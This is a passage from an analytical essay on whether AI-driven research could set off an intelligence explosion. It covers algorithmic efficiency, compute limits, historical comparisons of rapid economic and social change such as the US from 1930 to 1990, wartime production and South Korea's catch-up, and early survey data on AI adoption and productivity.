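The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency can be misleading. If a company trained ever larger models of one modern design without changing it, its algorithms would appear to get 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with a standard transformer.

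If computing power stopped growing, existing algorithmic improvements would stop gaining value. New ones of the same type would also be harder to find, since they might look useless or even harmful in any experiment a company could afford. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The evidence has gaps. The largest model tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. The experiments did not cover better data, which Patel found to be the main source of recent progress in the first stage of training, or reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models get rewards for good answers. The transformer would also have been a great discovery even if computing power had stopped growing in 2017, because its gain over the LSTM at that year's scale was already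 about 77-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the argument counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Estimates of r divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. If the efficiency figure includes gains that came from larger training runs, r is too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. The size of the error depends on how far back the comparison starts. Gundlach and colleagues compare models across eleven years, during which training runs grew enormously. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their newest algorithms with those from a few months or a year earlier.

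Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look roughly three times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms on only 10^25 operations. If matching that smaller model with the old algorithms would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain on fixed chips is 2.5-fold.

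In this example, the correction lowers r by roughly a fifth. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it would bring an estimate of 1.2 down to about 1, the threshold for an explosion. The correction also removes only part of the problem, because the company may have found its 2026 algorithms through experiments that it could not have run on its 2025 chips. AI companies could make Davidson's comparison with data they already have, and publishing the result would be more useful than further arguments about 2012.

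### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published part of the relevant evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives figures on how well each Claude model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

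Kaplan also argues, in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they account for most of the growth in capability. As AI makes research more productive, Kaplan suggests, a developer might stay among the leaders without any single training run going above 10^26 operations. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may keep speeding up even if training runs barely grow, because AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms.

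This is good evidence that the size of the final training run does not limit Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the supply of chips doesn't, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning also need a great deal of compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic made its algorithmic progress while its stock of chips was growing, so its record can't show how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed stock.

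The disclosure is also compatible with what Gundlach and colleagues found. A run of 10^26 operations is thousands of times larger than the 2023 scale they used, so improvements that depend on scale could already be having their full effect. To test their conclusion, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's training runs grew from one model to the next, which they can't work out from an upper limit.

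The limit may not apply to the strongest models either. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models is consistent with the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations.

Some of the gains came after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predict text equally well, but their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose from 130 to 133 to about 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues studied only the first stage, so their account of past progress may be a poor guide to current progress, which comes partly from the second stage.

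### More kinds of work or cheaper work

Chips also limit how many AI researchers a company can run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two ways better AI adds to research. It can do more kinds of research tasks, or do the same tasks with less computing power. Most models of an intelligence explosion combine the two, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, progress with a fixed supply of chips keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

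Suppose AI gets cheaper but can do only 80% of research tasks. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, research can go at most five times as fast, by the same reasoning as in Eth and Davidson's example of partial automation. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of others, which raises the limit to about 62 times. Either limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. If it learns them too slowly, people become the bottleneck and progress slows.

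Suppose AI learns to do new tasks but never needs less computing power to run. A company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 4,000. The company never has more than the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI learns. Since improvements keep getting harder to find, a staff of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each of the two, and both must be above 1:

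| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the same tasks more cheaply | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Doing more kinds of task | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The first return is r, applied to the compute needed to run AI. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This compute requirement is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations and the main source of uncertainty. Self-sustaining acceleration never happens in the fifth of simulations where the requirement falls slowest, but it happens 85% of the time in the fifth where it falls fastest.

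The estimate of 2.5-fold combines four sources whose figures differ by a factor of more than ten. One is the part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study that doesn't depend on scale, which is about 9% a year. At that rate, the return would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion. But this figure is for the compute needed to train a model rather than to run a finished one. The most direct of the four sources measures the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on hard science questions, and this has fallen about 3.2-fold a year.

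The second return is probably too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and uses METR's time horizons to measure that length. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work, and the horizon has recently doubled every four to five months. But a longer time horizon on well-specified programming tasks doesn't show that the judgement agents lacked in the shadow evaluations is improving at the same rate.

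Tadepalli warns that 49% is only the share of simulations that accelerate, not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute. If thinking and experiments are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a shortage of experiments could stop an explosion even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. But the model also leaves out the possibility that much better judgement could get far more out of each experiment, because it counts AI that is better than the best researchers at a task only as a cheaper way of doing that task.

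### Work that has to be done in order

The number of researchers also matters less when each step of a project depends on the one before. For example, if a project has ten experiments that each take three days to plan and two days to run, and planning for each can't start until the previous one has finished, the project takes 50 days. A hundred more researchers could work on a hundred other projects, if there were enough chips, but they couldn't finish this one much sooner.

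Faster researchers help more. If AI thinks 30 times as fast as a person, planning takes about two and a half hours instead of three days, and the whole project takes 21 days, which is 2.4 times as fast. Almost all of that time goes to running the experiments, so an even faster AI would save at most one more day. The project could speed up much further only if the experiments became shorter, for example because better algorithms needed less training, or if the researchers found a way to skip some.

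When each experiment depends on the result of the last, most of the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden assume after full automation would sit idle while experiments ran. How much this slows the field depends on what share of AI research consists of long chains of such experiments. Tuning a program to run faster can often be split into many separate attempts. A new model design may need a series of larger and larger tests, because success at one size doesn't guarantee success at the next.

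### How fast the stock of chips can grow

In practice companies keep adding chips, and the economic loops described earlier could help pay for them. The value of those chips depends on the same elasticity. Suppose that AI raises research labour tenfold in one year. The table compares the growth in research effort if experimental compute also triples with the growth if it stays the same, again starting from equal weights:

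| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Compute triples | Compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.1-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | 5.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

A halt in the supply of chips would remove most of the benefit of better AI researchers if thinking and compute are complements, but only about a quarter of it if they are strong substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that electric power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply of compute. Lenders might provide less capital if AI earned less than they expected, which would slow purchases of chips even if the technology kept improving. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and Reuters reported in November that the Bank of England saw growing risks to the financial system from borrowing for AI.

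Data centres also need land and permission to build. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict them. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that opponents of data centres won almost everywhere. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and the opponents' reasons included electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

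These votes reflect how unpopular data centres have become, but they cover a small part of the country, and companies can often build elsewhere. For now, local opposition is more likely to cause delays and raise costs than to stop the growth of computing power, which fits METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year. A software explosion might happen within months, far less time than it takes to plan and build a new data centre, so the supply of chips during it would depend mostly on decisions that companies, lenders and voters had already made.

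## What 1930 to 1990 and other periods of fast change show

History gives some idea of the extent to which faster research could compress social change. The United States from 1930 to 1990 is a good example because official statistics cover most of the period. At the start, horses still pulled ploughs on most farms, and by the end people had personal computers. At ten times the speed, those sixty years of change would have taken six.

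### Sixty years in the United States

In the table below, the figures for life expectancy and telephones come from two U.S. Census Bureau tables, *Expectation of Life at Birth by Race and Sex* and *Selected Communications Media*, and those for farm workers come from the National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995). Output per person in 1990 comes from the Census Bureau's *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items* (2003), and the 1930 figure is approximate. Shmoop's study guide *The 1920s Statistics* puts the share of homes with electricity at 68% in 1929, and a newspaper item from the time, *Steps of Progress*, reports that power lines reached almost 10% of farms in June 1930.

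| Measure | 1930 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 59.7 years | 75.4 years |
| Output per person, in 1996 dollars | About $6,100 | $26,834 |
| Share of workers in farming | 21% | 3% |
| Households with a telephone | 40.9% | 93.3% |
| Homes with electricity | About 68% | Nearly all |
| Farms with electricity from a power line | About 10% | Nearly all |

These averages conceal wide differences by race and state. According to Information Please, Black Americans had a life expectancy of 48.1 years in 1930. By 1990 it had risen 21 years, compared with about 15 years for white Americans. In 1960, when about four in five American homes had a telephone, 55% of homes in Mississippi had none, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*.

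Progress was also uneven over time. Almost two-thirds of the gain in life expectancy came by 1954, and over the next 14 years life expectancy rose only from 69.6 to 70.2 years. The share of households with a telephone fell to 31.3% in 1933 and did not pass its 1930 level again until 1942, but the share with a radio rose from 39% to 73% over the 1930s. A likely reason is that a family paid for a radio once, while a telephone required a line to the house and a monthly bill.

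### What set the pace

Suppose research had taken no time, so that Americans in 1930 already had every scientific paper and blueprint of 1990. They would still have had to build factories, buy equipment, change laws and persuade one another. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of what they could have finished by 1936.

| Change | Main dates | What mostly set the pace | Possible in six years? |
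|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Penicillin discovered in 1928, in mass production by 1944 | Research into how to make it | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Fission discovered in 1938, first bomb test in 1945 | Building plants to make the explosive material | Yes, for a few bombs |
| Television | In 9% of households in 1950 and 72% in 1956 | Cheap sets and enough stations | Yes |
| Contraceptive pill | Approved in 1960, legal for unmarried people in every state from 1972 | Research, then law | Yes, if the law allowed it |
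| Jet travel | First jet flight in 1939, regular American service from 1958 | Research, then fleets and airports | In part |
| Computers | First electronic machines in the 1940s, in about 15% of homes by 1989 | Research and successive generations of chip factories | In part |
| Electricity and telephones for nearly everyone | See the first table | Building networks | Unlikely |
| The move off the farm | See the first table | Replacing equipment and moving people | No |
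| Civil rights | School segregation ruled unlawful in 1954, major laws in 1964 and 1965 | Law and the turnover of generations | The laws, but not the attitudes |

Drugs and household goods could have spread fastest. Television went from 9% to 72% of households in six years without faster research, and video recorders went from 5.5% to 65% of homes with a television between 1983 and 1989. Some changes on farms were as quick. The economist Zvi Griliches found that Iowa farmers went from planting hybrid corn on about a tenth of their corn land to about nine-tenths in roughly four years. They bought seed every year, so switching didn't require them to scrap equipment. Farmers in the South started years later, mainly because breeders had to develop hybrids for each region, and instant research would have removed that delay.

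Tractors spread more slowly. Early in the century American farms used 22 million work animals, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. Practical tractors were on sale by 1920 but did not outnumber horses and mules on farms until the mid-1950s. The farm population fell from 30.4 million in 1930 to 4.6 million in 1990. To match that fall in six years, more than four million people a year would have had to leave farms, and each would have needed a home and most a different job.

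Income growth shows the difficulty most clearly. Output per person rose 4.4-fold from 1930 to 1990, or about 2.5% a year. (1930 was a depression year, and the increase from 1929 is about fourfold.) Fitting the same gain into six years would take growth of 28% a year. In a rich country, the stock of buildings, machines and roads is worth roughly three years of output. If that stock has to grow as fast as output, the country must invest 3 × 28%, or 84%, of everything it produces, on top of replacing whatever wears out. The United States devoted only about 40% of its output to the Second World War at the war's height.

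Better technology could lower this requirement by getting more output from each machine. The self-copying factories that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would grow by about 32% a year, just fast enough. But these factories need robots that nobody could have built from 1990 blueprints. With instant research alone, Americans in 1936 would have had most of the medicines and many of the household goods of 1990, but incomes much closer to those of 1930.

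Laws can change quickly or slowly, regardless of technology. Congress did not need a new technology to pass the Civil Rights Act, and could have passed it decades earlier. Connecticut banned even married couples from using contraceptives until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1965, five years after the pill went on sale.

Attitudes usually take longer to change. In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 48% approved in 1991. Part of this change came from people changing their minds, which could in principle have happened sooner. The rest came from younger generations replacing older ones. Someone who was 21 in 1930 was 81 in 1990, so the adult population of 1990 was made up almost entirely of different people, whereas only about one adult in ten is new after six years.

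People can also be slow to act on research that concerns their own lives. Doctors published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965 and about 25% did in 1990. The decline in smoking and better treatment of high blood pressure helped reduce deaths from heart disease, and this reduction produced much of the later gain in life expectancy. Faster research could have supplied the evidence and the drugs sooner, but smokers would still have had to quit.

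### The century after 1925 in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening in a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and after the European empires break up, 30 new states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the group would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

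The danger comes from some processes speeding up more than others. If everything sped up equally, including thought, the same events would happen in the same order. But technology could advance ten times as fast while people still think, talk and learn at their usual speed and parliaments keep to their usual calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

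The second picture is more useful than the first. Even with faster research, the missile crisis would still have lasted about thirteen days, not 31 hours, because much of its length came from the speed of ships and the time the two governments took to understand each other. But new weapons and crises would have arrived much more often, and the same few officials would have had to deal with all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help such officials significantly, but not enough to remove the limit set by human brains and institutional schedules.

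Their list of the century's changes also includes decolonisation, feminism and environmentalism. Research contributed to some of these, as when the pill helped women pursue careers, but their pace depended heavily on law, political struggle and generational change. Tenfold faster research therefore gives us much more reason to expect a century's inventions in a decade than a century's political change. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) uses an even longer span, asking readers to imagine all the change since 1500 in five years, a hundredfold acceleration. Most of the change since 1500 was social as well as technical, which makes the comparison vivid but hard to use as a forecast.

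### Which decades to speed up

How much change a tenfold acceleration would bring depends on which decades are the baseline. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because electricity, running water, the car, modern medicine and the telephone changed nearly every part of daily life. Many of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses with cars or connecting its homes to clean water, could happen only once. In Gordon's view, progress since 1970 has been narrower, mostly in entertainment, communication and computing.

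Gordon's main statistical evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. It grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, and by about 0.6% a year between 1970 and 2014. A promise of "a century in a decade" is therefore ambiguous, because ten years at ten times the earlier rate would multiply productivity by 5.7, while ten years at ten times the later rate would multiply it by only 1.8.

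Official life expectancy figures fit Gordon's reading. Americans gained 12.4 years between 1900 and 1930, 10 years between 1930 and 1960, and 5.7 years between 1960 and 1990, although the earliest figures cover only some states. The gains shrank while spending on medical research rose steeply. One reason is that preventing an infant's death adds far more years to the average than preventing an old person's. To match the earlier gains, faster research would therefore have to achieve more than past research did, for example by slowing ageing itself.

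The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, sees a steadier process, in which technology has transformed roughly a fifth of the economy every thirty years since 1870. If that is right, the starting decade matters less, and a tenfold acceleration would transform a fifth of the economy every three years. The two readings can be reconciled. Even if a fifth of the economy changes in every generation, people's lives improve more when that fifth provides food, water and heat than when it provides office services.

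Alexander Field disputes the timing of the peak. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), he argues that the 1930s were the most technologically productive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. He compares 1929 with 1941, when the economy had largely recovered, so the slump in between doesn't distort the result. Output outside farming and government was at least a third higher in 1941, although businesses used hardly any more labour or capital. In an earlier paper, he put productivity growth between those years at about 2.3% a year, compared with about 2% in the 1920s and 1.9% from 1948 to 1973. Much of the gain came from new roads, which made trucking cheaper, and from industrial research. Manufacturers employed about 11,000 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and about 28,000 in 1940.

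The choice of 1941 helps Field's case because factories were already producing for the war, though Field tries to adjust for this. If he is even roughly right, technical progress was very fast in a decade when up to a quarter of workers had no job and millions of households gave up their telephones. People at the time could easily have thought that progress had stopped. Rapid research could coincide with a slump again, for example if AI investors lost a lot of money while the technology kept improving.

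Paul David studied the opposite case, electric power, which everyone could see but which did little for productivity at first. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David notes that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only about half by 1920. Many owners had begun by replacing a steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts as before. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few wanted to tear down a factory that still ran, so much of the change had to wait for new buildings. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

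David was trying to explain why computers had not raised productivity by 1990, and suggested that their benefits would come later too. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then faded after about ten years. This supports David's account of the delay, but one successful prediction doesn't establish that such delays normally last forty years. The length of the delay depends on what users have to replace. Families didn't have to tear anything down to buy a television, and corn farmers only had to order different seed.

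### How fast a country can build in wartime

War production shows what a rich country can do when almost everyone agrees on the goal. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks. Penicillin production rose roughly eightyfold between 1943 and 1944. National output grew by about 60% between 1940 and 1943, or nearly 18% a year.

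Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor and converted their plants to make tanks and aircraft, which counts against any claim that institutions can only change slowly. But the conditions were unusual. About one worker in seven had no job in 1940, so the United States could expand production without drawing all the new workers from other jobs. The government was a single customer that would buy whatever factories made, and it rationed goods for everyone else. Even then, economic growth fell well short of the 28% a year needed to fit the income gains of 1930 to 1990 into six years.

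Economists disagree about how the wartime rush affected technology. Gordon thinks that wartime pressure taught firms to produce more efficiently and that the government's new plants and machine tools helped the economy long afterwards. Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war because firms suddenly switched to products they had little experience making. He argues that the war used up knowledge from the 1930s faster than it produced new knowledge. Both accept that the aircraft got built, but they disagree about whether an emergency makes an economy better at producing things in general, which a long acceleration would require.

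The atomic bomb is the best wartime example of a project that combined research with construction. The first test came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and most of the money went on enormous plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium. Linch (2026) observes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to a bomb. They might have chosen among the competing production methods sooner, but the construction crews would have worked at the same speed.

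Second Thoughts estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, annual spending on AI is about 15 times the peak for the Apollo programme and 25 times the peak for the Manhattan Project, and could pass America's peak annual spending on the Second World War within a few years. But the economy is now far larger, and so far it has not been reorganised for AI on anything like the wartime scale. The war took about 40% of American output, while the roughly $500 billion that companies spent on data centres in 2025 was less than 2%.

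### Catching up with existing technology

Fast-growing poor countries come closest to a test of instant research, because other countries have already made the discoveries they need. The table compares South Korea, one of the most successful cases, with the countries that went through similar changes first.

| Change | First time | South Korea | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of workers falls from about 64% to 18% | 90 years (United States, 1850–1940) | 27 years (1963–1990) | 3.3 times |
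| Output per person rises from about $1,200 to about $8,700, in 1990 dollars | About 120 years (United States, from 1820) | 30 years (1960–1990) | 4 times |
| Output per person doubles early in industrialisation | 58 years (Britain, 1780–1838) | 11 years (1966–1977) | 5.3 times |

The American farm figures come from the National Research Council, the output levels from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the doubling times from the World Bank's *World Development Report 1991*. That report also shows China doubling its output per person in the ten years from 1977, although official Chinese statistics from that period may overstate growth.

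South Korea could import machines, copy production methods and send students abroad, but it still went through these changes only three to five times as fast as the pioneers, not ten times. It had to build roads, power stations and steelworks, move millions of people to cities, and educate a generation of children before they could work as engineers. The United States of 1930 would have faced largely the same delays even with the knowledge of 1990.

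Many other countries had access to the same technology but grew slowly or not at all. Wars, bad government and closed markets held them back, and better research would not have fixed those problems. South Korea's record is therefore close to the best any country has achieved with borrowed technology, and far above what was typical.

80,000 Hours claims that feedback loops from AI could speed up societal change by 10 or even 100 times. The catch-up record doesn't rule this out, because AI could remove some of the delays that South Korea faced. A company can copy a trained AI engineer in seconds, whereas South Korea needed about twenty years to raise and educate a human one. Robots could also build roads and factories without drawing workers from farms. But the first countries with economies run largely by AI will have to find out by trial and error which industries, laws and city plans work,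 while South Koreans could look at what had worked in Japan or the United States.

The historical record therefore makes it plausible that ordinary economic and social change could happen three to five times faster if research became nearly instant. A tenfold acceleration would need something more, most likely machines that replace human labour in building things as well as in research.

### Whether growth is due for another jump

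A much longer view of history seems to favour larger accelerations. Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), divided the economic history of humanity into three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In a later essay Hanson gave these approximate figures:

| Period | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years |
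| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

Farming made economic growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. A third jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson also found that the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next began. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so another jump could come this century if the pattern holds. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period of this kind.

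The caution is right, because the pattern consists of only two jumps and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. Estimates of that output are mostly guesses about population multiplied by a guess about the minimum each person needed to survive.

Other researchers see continuous acceleration instead of separate jumps. Holden Karnofsky's *"Most Important Century" Series* argues that advanced AI could bring explosive growth this century. Karnofsky draws partly on work by David Roodman, who in 2020 fitted a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Growth on this curve speeds up as the economy gets larger, and in Roodman's central projection output becomes infinite around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the past trend is unstable and that growth could explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

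Second Thoughts also describes long-run growth as faster than exponential and treats this as a reason to expect another transformation. One reader objected that the line has been straight since about 1950 on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady percentage growth. The reader is right about the recent period. Growth in the world economy has, if anything, slowed since the 1960s, and Roodman's curve would have predicted faster growth in recent decades than occurred. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that the older data are too poor to show continuous acceleration, and that they fit a single great change around the Industrial Revolution about equally well.

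For most of history, a larger population had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported a larger population. The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that this loop could account for the long-run acceleration of population growth. Growth stopped speeding up when the loop broke, as people in richer countries began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, so extra output no longer produces many extra people to have ideas.

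AI could restore the loop if companies can turn extra output into extra researchers by buying chips. Economic models of AI growth rely on the same mechanism, so the long-run record isn't separate evidence that AI will have this effect. It does make it more credible that AI would have this effect if companies could buy researchers in this way. An economy that could produce workers as easily as it produces machines would resemble the one that sped up for thousands of years more than the one that has grown steadily since 1950. The old loop took centuries because children needed food and time to grow up, while the speed of a new one would depend on how fast people or their robots could build chip factories and power stations.

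## How fast AI reaches work and output

Early statistics from 2025 and 2026 show that firms and individuals have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, but it has so far had little measurable effect on what most of them produce.

### How long adoption usually takes

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 166 countries took to begin using 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. This adoption lag, counted from a technology's invention, averaged 45 years, but it was shorter for newer technologies. It averaged more than a century for steam and motor ships, about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones, and less than ten for the internet.

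By this measure AI has had almost no lag, because people could reach ChatGPT through phones and computers they already owned. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that about 39% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Adoption had reached about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and for personal computers three years after IBM launched its first.

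An adoption lag measures when people start using a technology, but the economic effect depends more on how much they use it afterwards. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. They attribute most of the widening income gap between these countries to the two patterns. AI may be following a similar course within rich countries, where most offices have it but use it for little of their work.

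### What executives report

The best evidence on firms comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions. Three of the four surveys belong to central banks, which check who is answering. Results from the American and British surveys have tracked national output and employment well for ten years.

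| | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity in three years | Expected productivity gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than 90% also reported no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity over three years was about 0.3%.

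The adoption figures overstate how widespread AI is. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses any of several technologies, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning, and only 41% of firms use language models to generate text. The US Census Bureau's survey put adoption at 18% of businesses in December 2025, compared with 78% in this survey. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps between surveys to differences in timing, wording and the mix of firms.

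Light use partly explains the small effects. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their output in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or less than 4%. But use is growing quickly. Among British executives, it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%.

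The survey also defines productivity as sales per employee. A firm that uses AI to write better reports or answer customers faster shows no gain until it sells more or needs fewer people. In a separate survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between the gains firms perceive and the gains in their accounts. They think it probably reflects a delay before revenue arrives. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions.

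The executives' expectations are harder to judge. Their one-year forecasts of sales and employment have been accurate, but those concerned ordinary business. They answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and British executives had already raised their expected gain from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025. Executives chose among five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so the average could not have exceeded 7.5% even if all 6,000 had expected AI to double their firm's productivity.

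### Productivity in the national statistics

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%.

A single quarter is poor evidence of a lasting change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put productivity growth at 5.2% in the same quarter of 2025, but growth averaged only about 1.6% a year over the next three quarters. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

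Productivity growth has nevertheless been faster than before the pandemic. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* gives an average of 2.6% a year from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% from 2013 to 2018. AI probably explains little of this 1.5-percentage-point increase, which began when hardly any firms used generative AI. The gains executives report from AI come to only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

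The gains are also uneven. Over the latest year, productivity at non-financial corporations rose 5.0%, which is unusually fast, while manufacturing productivity fell 0.1%. The bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, an industrial explosion of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would have to show up in manufacturing, where there is no sign of one.

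Output statistics miss some of the benefit people get from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots, and the total was well above the revenue of the companies that sell them. Search engines and online maps were also worth more to users than the revenue they brought in, but they did not compress decades of social change into years.

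### Why the employment studies disagree

Studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to contradict one another. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

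Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, 10 of them under 26. If firms employ 19% fewer of the young workers, the occupation loses about two people, or none if firms hire two older workers instead. There can therefore be a large employment gap for young workers even when total employment is stable. Hiring also changes before headcount does. British executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which mostly affects those looking for a first job.

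The causes are harder to agree on. Interest rates rose in 2022 and many technology firms ended a hiring boom at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so young programmers might have struggled even without AI. In the Canadian study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which supports this explanation. The American study compares workers within the same firm. This controls for shocks that affect the whole firm, but not for a firm's decision to stop training beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but none of the three studies found a large fall in total employment.

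### Where change took months

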